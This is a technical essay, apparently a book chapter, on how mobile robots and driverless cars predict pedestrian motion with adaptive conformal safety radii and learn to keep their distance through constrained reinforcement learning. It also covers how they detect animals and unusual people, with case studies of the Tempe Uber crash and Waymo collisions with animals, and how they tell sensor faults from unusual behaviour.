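Suppose three copies of the method run together, one for each learning rate in the table. All start with a radius of 0.05 metres, and every forecast is suddenly off by 0.6 metres. After three misses, or 0.75 seconds, the fastest copy has a radius of 0.59 metres. Its weight has risen from 33% to about 52%, using η = 2.6, the value from Gibbs and Candès's formula for three copies. A weighted average of the radii would then be 0.43 metres, compared with 0.32 for a single learning rate of 0.1. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the formula is designed for losses measured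 in probability, not metres. The example still shows that combining rates shortens the lag without removing it, since the weights also need a few misses to change.

In a simulation by Gibbs and Candès, the size of the shifts in the data jumped and later fell back. DtACI raised its average learning rate soon after the jump. An older method, which gives all past losses similar importance, raised its rate late and never lowered it again. DtACI was slightly worse when nothing changed. It also loses the exact long-run guarantee unless its weights change more and more slowly over time, although Gibbs and Candès found the resulting bias too small to matter in practice.

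All of these updates happen only after an error. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a second model that forecasts the size of the next errors. They tested it on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, with a coverage target of 80%. During ten weeks of a winter wave, the official forecast's regions contained the true figure twice and the corrected regions seven times, partly because the second model had learned from errors in other states. A robot could similarly use errors from other pedestrians, but only if the new person is unusual in the same way as an earlier one.

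In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2025) try to shorten recovery time, the number of steps until coverage returns to its target after a shift. Each time a data point arrives, their method refits the predictor and recalculates all the recent errors, so the prediction region no longer depends on errors from an outdated model. The quick recalculation works only for certain kinds of regression, which exclude most of the neural networks that forecast pedestrians.

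### Giving the radius to the policy

Yao and colleagues run DtACI separately for each person and each of the five forecast steps. They use the three learning rates in the table above, with starting radii from 0.1 metres for one step ahead to 0.5 metres for five. On recorded simulated walks, coverage for the five steps was between 90.2% and 92.3%, against a target of 90%. The loss formula in their paper has the weights 0.1 and 0.9 swapped, which would favour regions that are too small, but the measured coverage suggests this is only a misprint.

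The policy receives the conformal radii as inputs, along with the forecast positions. The radii also help define zones around each person that the robot should stay out of. The radius of a zone around a forecast position is the sum of the robot's radius, the person's radius and the conformal radius. Yao and colleagues draw these zones for the next two steps and add one around the person's current position, with a fixed margin of 0.25 metres. The cost at each time step is 2.5 times the robot's deepest intrusion into any zone.

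Suppose the robot's centre is 0.7 metres from a person's forecast position, and the two bodies have radii of 0.2 and 0.3 metres. If the conformal radius is 0.1 metres, the zone extends 0.6 metres and the cost is zero. If recent errors in forecasting that person's movements have raised the conformal radius to 0.5 metres, the zone extends 1 metre, so the robot intrudes by 0.3 metres and the cost is 0.75.

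Yao and colleagues use constrained reinforcement learning to make the policy respect these costs. They set a limit on the average cost per episode and subtract the cost from the reward with an adjustable weight. During training, the weight rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use a fixed weight, which the designers would have to guess. The strictest limit Yao and colleagues tested was 0.4 per episode, and a single step like the one above incurs a cost of almost twice that.

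The training constraint limits intrusions into the safety zones rather than collisions, because collisions are so rare that the policy would seldom get feedback from them. Intrusions are more frequent, so the policy can learn from them that it is too close before it hits anyone.

### Rushing people and groups

In the crowd they were trained for, the robots with the full method reached the goal in 96.93% of episodes and collided in 2.93%. In the test with rushing people mentioned in the previous section, success fell to 87.17% and collisions rose to 12.75%. In another test, people walked in tight groups. The collision rates were:

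| Method | Familiar crowd | 20% rushing | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 27.52% | 34.96% | 46.72% |
| SafeCrowdNav, an earlier learned policy | 10.91% | 30.29% | 24.27% |
| CrowdNav++, an earlier learned policy | 13.81% | 26.67% | 18.13% |
| Same network, no radii and no cost limit | 7.33% | 25.81% | 28.93% |
| Radii as inputs only | 5.92% | 23.04% | 16.88% |
| Full method, constant-velocity forecasts | 3.73% | 12.75% | 5.41% |
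| Full method, learned forecasts | 2.93% | 12.75% | 5.71% |

Nobody in these crowds avoided the robot, which probably explains why ORCA did so badly, since it makes only half of each swerve.

When people rushed, giving the policy the radii as inputs lowered the collision rate only from 25.81% to 23.04%. Adding the cost limit almost halved it. A policy can learn to ignore an input that rarely matters in training, but the cost limit forces it to keep its distance when the radius is large.

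The learned predictor was no better than simply extending each person's current velocity, either with rushing people or with groups.

Some of the benefit may come from general caution. With rushing people, the full method took 18.3 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 13.3 for the network without radii or a cost limit. Although the full method had the fewest collisions, it still had more than four times as many as with the familiar crowd.

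Yao and colleagues also describe a weakness at the start of a track. The predictor has little information about a person who has just come into view, so its errors are too large for the starting radii to cover. The radii widen enough after several steps. An ordinary walker leaves time for that, but a sprinting child may be observed only six or seven times.

In a test on the real robot, a person circled the robot, a motion the predictor forecast badly, and then stood still. The region took about 3 seconds to shrink to almost nothing. This roughly matches the update rule, since at six updates a second the fastest copy can shrink by 0.36 metres in that time.

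### Ellipses instead of circles

A circular safety zone must extend far enough in every direction to cover the largest forecast errors, even if nearly all the errors lie along one line. If a predictor underestimates a runner's speed, for example, the runner ends up farther forward than predicted but hardly off to the side. A circle that covers this error also blocks free space on both sides that the robot could have used to pass.

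Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, replace the circle with an ellipse whose shape follows the directions of past errors. For each person, the robot adds up a matrix

B = I + Σ e eᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and e is an error with a forward and a sideways part. It then rescales B so that only the shape remains, and DtACI sets the size.

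Suppose ten forecasts in a row were 0.8 metres short forwards and exactly right sideways. Then B has entries 1 + 10 × 0.64 = 7.4 forwards and 1 sideways, and the ellipse is √7.4 = 2.7 times as long as it is wide. To cover an error of 0.8 metres, it extends 0.8 metres forwards and backwards but only 0.29 metres to each side. Its area is 0.74 square metres, compared with 2.01 for the circle.

The ellipse's shape also adapts slowly. After one such error, it is only 1.3 times as long as it is wide. Old errors stay in the matrix permanently, so an ellipse that has become long and narrow is slow to change. If the runner in the example suddenly turns and ends up half a metre to the side, they are outside the ellipse but would have been inside the circle.

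### A penalty set by the worst episodes

Li and colleagues also changed how training sets the weight on cost. The average cost can stay low despite a few terrible episodes. If 95 episodes have a cost of 1 and five have a cost of 30, the average is only 2.45. Their method compares the average cost of the worst 5% of recent episodes, known as the conditional value at risk, with a limit of 8. In this example that average is 30, so the weight rises and the policy becomes more cautious.

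They compared the result with the method of Yao and colleagues in three unfamiliar crowds. In the crossing flow, 11 or 12 people cut across the robot's route from both sides at about 1.8 metres per second. In the merging flow, people approached from both sides and then continued together through a narrow area. In the last test, three-quarters of the people sped up mid-episode, from 0.8 to 1.8 times their normal speed. Li and colleagues also tested circles with their new training method, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. The collision rates were:

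| Crowd | Yao and colleagues | New training, circles | New training, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing flow | 26.80% | 25.52% | 21.36% |
| Merging flow | 19.92% | 15.20% | 13.28% |
| People speeding up | 30.08% | 25.12% | 24.32% |

When people sped up, nearly all the improvement came from the new training. The ellipses accounted for only 0.8 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated tests. They helped most in the crossing flow, where the errors had a clear direction. In a familiar crowd, the whole method made little difference, with collisions in 2.24% of episodes compared with 2.72%.

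The smaller regions let the robot pass closer to people. When people sped up, it spent 5.59% of its time in places they were about to occupy, compared with 3.89% for the method of Yao and colleagues. The robot had fewer collisions but still hit someone in almost a quarter of these episodes, in which the fastest people moved at about a brisk walking pace.

### Why coverage falls when behaviour changes

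Li and colleagues also measured coverage at several moments in the crossing flow, again with a target of 90%. For forecasts one step ahead, the results were:

| Time step | Coverage, circles | Average area | Coverage, ellipses | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2.5 s) | 88.03% | 0.10 m² | 88.40% | 0.09 m² |
| 40 (10 s) | 52.28% | 1.07 m² | 74.03% | 0.56 m² |
| 80 (20 s) | 91.38% | 2.06 m² | 89.66% | 0.45 m² |

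At step 40, almost half of the people were outside their circles. The circles had grown to about ten times their earlier area, but the forecast errors had grown faster.

This drop happens because the update keeps shrinking the region while people are predictable, until it misses one forecast in ten. The robot needs a large safety zone when someone moves in an unusual way, but the region tends to be small at that moment. The better the earlier forecasts were, the smaller the region is and the more misses it takes to widen it enough.

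The ellipses recovered faster because each increase in size extends them further in the direction of the errors than it would extend a circle. In the earlier example, raising the ellipse's size setting by 0.09 extends it forwards by 0.15 metres, while the circle's radius grows by 0.09 metres.

The apparent full recovery at step 80 calls for some caution. Successful trips lasted 17 to 19 seconds on average, so many episodes had ended by then. The remaining ones may have been unusual, and the crossing people may already have passed. Averaged over all time steps, coverage for one-step forecasts was 76.72% with circles and 81.37% with ellipses, so neither reached the target on average within an episode.

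A cap on the radius can lower coverage further. Li and colleagues limit the radius that the robot uses to 1 metre, and they acknowledge that this removes the guarantee of 90% coverage. For example, if a person walking at 1.8 metres per second turns round, a forecast for half a second ahead is off by 1.8 metres, which is more than the largest permitted radius. The internal radius can keep growing after such misses, so the long-run guarantee may still hold for it, but the robot does not use that radius to steer.

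The cap probably wasn't the main cause of the drop at step 40, because a circle with the average area at that step has a radius of 0.58 metres, well below the cap. Some people's circles may still have reached it. By step 80, the corresponding radius was 0.81 metres. Without the cap, a few circles with a radius of 2 metres could leave the robot no room to move in a 12-metre square.

### Forecasts that depend on the robot's own plan

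The robot itself can change how people behave. Dixit and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who stops because a robot has come too close. Forecast errors recorded in a crowd without a robot do not include that reaction, so a safety radius based on them may be wrong once the robot arrives. Huang and colleagues address this by testing each plan in a simulator before the robot carries it out.

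The robot first plans a path as if its forecasts were exact. It then runs several simulations in which it follows that path while the people around it pursue varying goals. It compares the predictor's forecasts with what the simulated people do, calculates a safety radius for each future step and plans again with those radii. The new path could change people's reactions, so the robot repeats the cycle a set number of times or until the plan and the radii stop changing.

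If the cycle settles and a path exists that satisfies all the constraints, the probability of avoiding everyone is at least

1 − α × N × K,

where N is the number of people and K is the number of future steps. In their experiments α was 0.05 and K was 5. With one person this gives 75%, but with ten people it gives −150%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee 95% with ten people, α would have to be 0.001, and the robot would need at least 999 simulated errors for each step to find the radius.

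Huang and colleagues ran 100 tests with ten people who followed ORCA. They counted a person as covered only if all five forecasts were within their radii. Coverage was 93% with the rehearsals, 85% with a fixed radius taken from a crowd without a robot, and 89% to 91% with two adaptive versions. All four methods succeeded in 98% or 99% of the tests, so the higher coverage did not produce fewer collisions. People who follow ORCA give way, which makes the task easy, so this experiment could hardly have shown a difference in safety.

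One rehearsal worked about as well as ten. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because people followed the same rule in the rehearsals and the tests. With real people, the rehearsals would be less accurate. Rehearsals can prepare the robot for a pedestrian who stops as it approaches, but only if the simulator includes that reaction. An adaptive radius doesn't need a model of how pedestrians react, but it responds only after the forecast has failed.

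The method also uses the same radii for everyone, so an unusual person affects the space around all the others. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) makes this effect stronger. It combines all the errors at a given moment into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the shared radius follows that number. If one person's forecast is off by 0.8 metres and nine others are off by 0.1 metres, the combined error is 0.85 metres, and a radius that covers it applies to all ten people. Separate radii, like those of Yao and colleagues, suit regional avoidance better, but the robot starts with a default radius for every new person.

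All these methods need a track before they can measure an error, so a dog that the detector misses gets no safety zone. Guo and colleagues account for missed detections in their upper limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone. They add the share of time steps in which the tracker has lost or never found a nearby person, and the share in which no available manoeuvre passes a safety check.

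## Recognising animals and people of unusual appearance

Most trackers depend on a detector with a fixed list of classes, such as person, bicycle and car. An animal or a person of unusual appearance may therefore be tracked under the wrong label, or may never be tracked and so have no safety zone.

*A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a robotic wheelchair with two cameras that record colour and depth. The developers restricted its detector, YOLO11x, to a single class, people. The pedestrian software reads the depth inside the box around each detected person and calculates their velocity from successive positions. A dog in front of the wheelchair would appear in the same depth images, but this software would not use those measurements.

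### What a wrong label does to the forecast

If the detector misses a dog, the robot has no forecast of the dog's movement. If the detector labels the dog as a person, the robot can still try to avoid it, but may predict that the dog will move like a person. A predictor that uses a walking pace of 1.3 metres per second would place a dog running at 5 metres per second 3.7 metres short of its true position after one second.

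Mistakes of this kind are common in laser data. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* that networks often labelled large unfamiliar objects as pedestrians or vehicles. One network labelled a chair standing in the road as a vehicle, with high certainty.

A label that keeps changing can do more harm than one that is consistently wrong, because some software starts a new track at each change. Suppose a sensor measures positions ten times a second with an error of 10 centimetres. By the earlier formula for speed errors, two positions give the speed only to within 1.4 metres per second, more than walking pace. Eleven positions, covering one second, give it to within 0.1 metres per second. A tracker that starts again every few tenths of a second never reaches that accuracy.

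### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's software gave each object a goal according to its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It then refined the forecast with the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. An object labelled "other", meaning unknown, had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could forecast such a person's crossing from their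 velocity only if it labelled them as a pedestrian throughout.

It never labelled this woman as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two forecasts above |
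| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software was designed not to brake hard if the braking it was allowed could no longer prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour.

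The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Even so, the software had enough time to avoid the collision. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At the car's speed of about 20 metres per second, stopping within those limits takes roughly 42 metres, so braking had to start about 2.1 seconds before impact. That left about 3.5 seconds after the first detection to determine that the pedestrian was crossing, and one second of unbroken tracking would probably have been enough.

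Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also allowed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and removed the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the collision. Because that version got the label right, the simulation doesn't show whether keeping the earlier positions would have been enough to prevent the collision if the labels had been wrong.

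A tracker should therefore attach past positions to the object rather than to its label, and use the label only to refine the forecast. Unknown objects need a forecast too, and assuming that they will stay still is a poor choice for animals. A safer default is to assume that they will continue at their measured velocity, with a wide prediction region around the forecast. The robot can then adjust this region with the conformal methods of the previous section, since they need only positions. Frequent label changes could also serve as a warning. The label in Tempe changed at least seven times in 4.4 seconds, and a robot could leave more room around any object whose label changes this often, though distant pedestrians might cause some false alarms.

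### Finding obstacles without naming them

A robot can also track objects without classifying them. The software removes the laser or depth readings that belong to the ground, groups neighbouring points among the rest into clusters and tracks each cluster. It can therefore track a dog or a wheelchair even if the detector never recognises either.

Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for removing ground readings are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. Small animals are close to the ground and return few readings. If a laser takes one reading per degree, its readings are 14 centimetres apart at 8 metres, so a dog 20 centimetres wide that approaches head-on returns one or two. At 3 metres it returns about four. A laser that scans a single horizontal plane 40 centimetres above the ground passes over a cat, so the robot needs a depth camera or a laser with several beams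 to detect it.

A cluster also doesn't show whether the object can move. A sitting dog and a full rubbish bag may look much the same, so the robot should leave slightly more room around both.

### Flagging unknown objects in laser scans

Some networks label the familiar parts of a laser scan and also give each point a score for how unfamiliar it is. Nekrasov and colleagues built the STU dataset to test such networks. They drove a car with a 128-beam laser past objects absent from the training data, most of which they had placed on the road themselves. A scan has about 100,000 points, and typically a few dozen belong to an unknown object.

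Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, describe a fast method called LIDO. The network turns each point into a list of numbers, called features, and learns a typical list for each known class. It then calculates

score = ½ × [(1 − similarity) × entropy + max(0, 1 − length² / 5)].

Similarity compares the point with the closest class. Entropy ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The last term uses a second feature vector. Training pushes the squared length of this vector above 5 for known classes, so a short vector suggests that the object may not belong to a known class.

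For example, a point on the road with a similarity of 0.95, an entropy of 0.1 and a squared length above 5 scores 0.0025. A point on an unknown object with values of 0.4, 0.8 and 2 scores 0.54. (This example omits LIDO's rescaling of the first term.) Multiplying by the entropy creates a weakness. If the network classifies a chair as a vehicle with near certainty, the entropy and therefore the first term are close to zero, however little the chair resembles a typical vehicle. Only the second term can then give the chair a high score.

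Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, add a network that tries to rebuild each point's features from six patterns learned in ordinary scenes. It should do this badly for an unknown object, but some ordinary points are hard to rebuild too. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare each error r with the errors found in ordinary scenes, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

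score = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ),

leaving out a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the errors have two independent parts with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. An error of 0.5 in the first part scores 1, while an equally large error in the second scores 25, because ordinary scenes hardly ever produce it.

The full method combines this score with a second network that labels known classes and learns from artificial obstacles. The results below are for the STU validation scans. "False flags" is the share of ordinary points that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the points on unknown objects. A method counts as finding an object if the outline it predicts and the true one overlap by more than half. COVAL is another method from 2026.

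| Method | Average precision | False flags | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 6.9% | 37.34% | 17.7% |
| LIDO | 27.5% | 34.86% | 31.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, rebuilding only | 85.1% | 0.69% | 60.3% |
| COVAL | 89.0% | 0.13% | 67.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, full method | 90.0% | 0.08% | 65.7% |

In a scan of 100,000 points, the ensemble would flag about 37,000 ordinary points and the best method about 80. Some of the improvement over LIDO may come from the training data, because Mosco and colleagues used no scans from the STU car. But the ensemble was trained on some of those scans and still came last.

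The full method also reported 331 false objects in 1,960 scans, or about one for every six scans. Some of these may be real objects with badly drawn outlines. At ten scans a second, this rate would produce between one and two false objects per second. That would be far too many if each triggered an emergency stop, but perhaps tolerable if each only added a little clearance.

It still missed a third of the objects under the strict overlap rule. This figure probably overstates the danger, because a robot can avoid an object after detecting only part of it, but some objects went completely undetected. When Jiang and colleagues trained the two networks separately and let each flag 0.1% of ordinary points, neither flagged any point on the object in 429 cases.

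These scores may not carry over to animals, because the objects included chairs and a computer monitor, while a running dog moves and changes shape. Averaging over as many as four earlier scans also raised the rebuilding network's average precision from 76.1% to 83.6%, but there are no earlier scans of a dog that has just come into view.

Speed matters as much as accuracy. LIDO takes 38 milliseconds per scan on a powerful graphics card, compared with 287 for an ensemble of three networks run in parallel and 861 for the same networks run in turn. A dog at full speed and a delivery robot approach each other at 10 metres per second, so the gap closes by 0.4 metres while LIDO processes a scan, by 2.9 metres with the parallel ensemble and by 8.6 metres with the sequential one. A dog that starts 8 metres away therefore reaches the robot before the sequential ensemble finishes. Jiang and colleagues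 give no running time for their method.

LIDO gains speed but loses accuracy. On real scans from a 32-beam laser with artificial objects inserted, its average precision was 6.8%, compared with 18.3% for the ensemble. It labelled familiar things in those scans with 60.6% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a standard network. A small robot is more likely to carry a 32-beam laser than a 128-beam one.

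### Unusual images and odd scenes

Robots can also use camera images to detect novelty. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) is an early example, based on the idea that an unfamiliar image may be harmless. For instance, a robot has no reason to stop in a corridor just because the walls are newly painted. The method replaces the unfamiliar image with several familiar ones that might correspond to it and predicts from each whether the robot will collide. If the predictions differ, the robot should be cautious.

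This could still fail with an animal. If no training image contains one, every replacement might show an empty corridor, and every prediction would then be that the way is clear. An ensemble fails in the same way when all its networks make the same mistake.

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, don't need a fixed list of classes. An engineer can ask such a model whether there is an animal in the road, or whether anything in the scene looks out of place. Mosco and colleagues note that researchers have recently begun to use CLIP, one such model, to mark unfamiliar areas of images. To support regional avoidance, the answer must include a location and arrive in time. If a model took one second per image, a dog running at full speed would reach the robot before the model produced an answer. The model would be more useful in slow situations that depend on context, such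 as a person kneeling beside a stopped car and reaching underneath it.

### Collisions with cats, dogs and wild animals

That situation arose in San Francisco on 27 October 2025, when a driverless Waymo taxi killed a cat called KitKat. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away. Two witnesses told Mission Local (2025) the cat had first sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds. Security video shows it then spent about 25 seconds under the stopped car, near the front right tyre, while a woman crouched beside the tyre and tried to get it out. The car drove off within seconds of her stepping back.

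The car was standing still, so braking distance was not the problem. The software either never detected the cat or lost track of it once it was out of view. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, suspects the second and said that driverless cars immediately lose track of whatever goes underneath them. Waymo did not respond to Mission Local's request for the car's video, which might show which happened.

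Many trackers predict that a hidden object will keep moving at its last measured velocity. They would predict that a cat walking under a car at 1 metre per second will come out on the other side after about two seconds. A safer rule would keep the car stationary until its sensors detect the animal leaving or someone checks.

On 30 November, another Waymo hit a small dog in the same city. In KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, the company confirms only that its car "made contact with a small, unleashed dog in the roadway". The dog reportedly had to be put down. According to Futurism, a passenger said in one account that the dog was rolling around in the middle of the road when the car drove over it, and in another that they had not seen the dog before the impact. If the dog was lying in the road, the car probably failed to detect it or to treat it as an obstacle. If the dog ran out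 at the last moment, the car may have had too little distance to brake.

American companies must report certain crashes to the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The descriptions are the companies' own, not the regulator's findings. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one from Waymo, in which a domestic animal ran into a Los Angeles street in May 2026 and the car slowed but still hit it. Platform Aeronaut also has Waymo's report of a similar collision with a raccoon in Texas in January 2026, with a test driver on board. If these descriptions are accurate, both cars detected the animal, so the cause was late detection, a poor forecast or too little braking distance.

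In May 2026, a deer ran into the road in Burlingame, California. Waymo's report on the incident, also copied by Platform Aeronaut, doesn't mention the car slowing, so the car may not have detected the deer. Even less is known about a Tesla robotaxi that hit an animal at 27 miles per hour in September 2025, because Tesla redacted most of its reports, according to TechSpot.

The official statistics don't show how common such collisions are. In an NHTSA presentation, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counts 1,437 reported crashes of light vehicles with automated driving between July 2021 and June 2025. In 21 of them the vehicle ran into a pedestrian or an animal, but the presentation puts both in a single category.

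### People whom detectors miss more often

Detectors also miss some people more often than others. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) used street images to test eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose network. They compared groups of pedestrians using the equal opportunity difference, which is the detection rate for one group minus the rate for another. Detection worsened more when something hid the lower-body joints than when it hid the head or upper body.

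The comparison covered poses and hidden joints, so any conclusion about children or wheelchair users is an inference. The bonnet of a parked car can hide most of a small child but only the legs of an adult. The wheels and frame of a wheelchair can hide a seated person's legs from the side, which may make wheelchair users harder to detect even in full view.

A small difference in detection rates can become a large difference in tracking. Suppose the detector finds one person in 95% of frames and another in 85%, with each frame independent of the others. After 20 frames, the first person has a 74% chance of meeting Yao and colleagues' 90% rule for keeping a track, and the second has only an 18% chance. Most of the time, the robot would therefore have no forecast or safety zone for the second person. Building tracks from unlabelled laser clusters would avoid this, because the robot could track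 the person before the detector recognised them.

Real incidents seldom show which stage was at fault. In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell over on a San Francisco crosswalk as a Waymo approached. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports her father's account that the car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her and nearly ran her over, while Waymo maintains that the car would not have hit her. A fallen toddler is both very low to the ground and in an unusual pose, but neither account shows when the car detected her.

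In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car in Santa Monica. Waymo said that its vehicle detected the child and slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. NHTSA said that the child had minor injuries. If the vehicle braked at 7 metres per second squared, it slowed over about 3.6 metres and needed 4.1 to stop, so braking 0.07 seconds earlier would have prevented the collision. The parked car may have hidden the child until it was too late to brake earlier, and in that case a lower speed would have helped but a better detector would not.

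## Telling faulty readings from unfamiliar behaviour

Unfamiliar behaviour and a faulty sensor can look the same at first, because both produce positions that the forecast did not predict. A robot can give more room to a person who is behaving unusually, but if a failed sensor hides people's positions, as in one test by Lütjens and colleagues, the robot usually has to slow down.

If the software discards a sprinting child's position as a sensor error, the robot keeps driving towards the child, but if it mistakes a sensor error for a child, the robot may swerve unnecessarily and hit a bystander.

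### How each fault appears in a track

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) sorts camera, laser and radar faults by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, the sensor's own software, and combinations of these. A tracker receives only positions, so it can't detect the cause directly, and different causes can have similar effects. For example, a worn timing circuit and a wet road can both remove laser readings.

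Noise scatters the measured positions around the true path. The track keeps roughly the right course, but its speed and direction jump about, much as they do when someone zigzags. If the laser is noisy, the walls also appear to jitter, which a zigzagging person would not cause. A detector whose position estimate hops between someone's legs is harder to spot, because it disturbs only that person's track.

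When detections drop out, the tracker usually extends the track at the last measured velocity for a short time and then deletes it. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026), a track survived at most two missed detections, 0.4 seconds apart, after which the robot's stopping rule treated the missing position as permission to proceed. The test used real video of pedestrians, with simulated robots standing among them. The detector found only 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in the other. The rule was meant to stop a robot when anyone came within half a metre, but it missed 57% of the dangerous moments in the first scene and 78% in the second, mostly because of missed detections. The cameras filmed from above, which made detection unusually hard, so a pavement robot should do better. It would still make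 the same mistake if its software assumed that nobody was there whenever it had no detection.

A person who reappears may also get a new track. *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation* (2026) reports five such identity switches in 20 minutes of trials with a real robot. A new track has no history, so any score for that person's unpredictability resets to its default.

Frozen values are more deceptive. Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second while its laser keeps repeating the same sweep. Every object appears to stay the same distance ahead, so the tracker's map shows everything moving forward at 1 metre per second. A person walking towards the robot seems to have turned round. But the walls seem to be moving too, which shows that the sensor is faulty.

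Dirt and glare can create a blind sector, where tracks end at one edge and new ones begin at the other. When the robot turns, dirt stays at the same angle to the robot, while glare from the sun stays in the same compass direction. In both cases the robot can identify which part of the scene it can't observe, so it can still avoid that region.

Miscalibration shifts positions without scattering them. If a knock turns the sensor by 2 degrees, a person 8 metres away appears 28 centimetres to one side of their true position, and a person 2 metres away appears 7 centimetres to one side. Someone who walks straight towards the robot between those distances therefore seems to drift sideways by 21 centimetres. If a second sensor is still correctly aligned, one person may produce two tracks.

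With a total loss, every track stops receiving detections at the same moment. People seldom all disappear at once.

### Time stamps and missing data

The simplest check is the age of the data. A laser that spins six times a second should deliver a sweep every 0.17 seconds, so a gap of 0.4 seconds means at least one sweep is missing. By then, a jogger moving at 3 metres per second is 1.2 metres from the last measured position. Comparing the camera's time stamps with the laser's also shows whether the two are out of sync, which would make a moving person appear in two places.

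A recent time stamp proves only that the sensor sent data, so the software should also check for repeated sweeps and count the readings in each direction. A low count doesn't always indicate a fault, since Possenti and colleagues note that wet asphalt and dark materials can absorb the laser's light.

These checks can't reveal a person whom the sensor measured but the detector missed. The detector's confidence can't either because, as *TRIM* (2026) points out, a missed object may produce no detection and so no confidence score. The raw readings can help. In *NavG* (2025), a detector failed to recognise a pedestrian standing close to a wall, but the policy also received laser data and still treated the person as an obstacle.

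### A jump of 1.5 metres

As an illustration, suppose a robot is waiting at a kerb while someone walks towards it at 1.3 metres per second. The laser places the person 6.0 metres away and, a quarter of a second later, 4.5 metres away. The implied speed is

1.5 / 0.25 = 6 metres per second.

A speed threshold can't distinguish a faulty reading from a real person or animal moving fast. Most joggers move at less than 6 metres per second, but a sprinting adult can reach that speed and a dog can exceed it.

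Acceleration is more informative. Going from 1.3 to 6 metres per second in a quarter of a second would require an acceleration of about 19 metres per second squared, almost twice that of a falling object. Even the Labradors that covered their first 5 metres in about a second needed only around 10, so the two positions can't both be accurate measurements of the same walker. If the track were new, there would be no earlier speed to compare with, and 6 metres per second could be correct.

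It would still be dangerous to delete the new position. A runner may have come out from behind the walker, and the tracker may have attached the runner's position to the walker's track. In that case the track is wrong but the runner is real. A second sensor, such as a depth camera, can separate the possibilities, given that the walker should now be about 5.7 metres away:

| Where the camera finds people | Most likely explanation |
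|---|---|
| Only at 5.7 m | The laser's new position is an error |
| At 5.7 m and 4.5 m | The tracker has confused two people |
| Only at 4.5 m | Someone is there, and the earlier position or speed was wrong |
| At neither distance | The camera has missed someone or has failed too |

Radar can help further because it measures velocity directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected signal. That change is

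2 × speed × transmitted frequency / speed of light.

Movement towards or away from a radar changes the frequency of the reflected signal, which is called the Doppler shift. For a car radar at 77 gigahertz, the shift is about 3,100 hertz for a runner approaching at 6 metres per second and 670 hertz for a walker approaching at 1.3 metres per second, so a single measurement can distinguish them. Somebody running straight across the radar's view produces almost no shift. Radar signals can also bounce off surrounding surfaces and create ghost objects, which appear where nothing is present.

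Without a second sensor, the robot has to wait for the next laser position. A runner would then be 3.0 metres away, and a walker about 5.3 metres. If the runner is real, they would close the gap by 1.5 metres in that time, so the robot should leave room around both possible positions while it waits.

### When the sensors disagree

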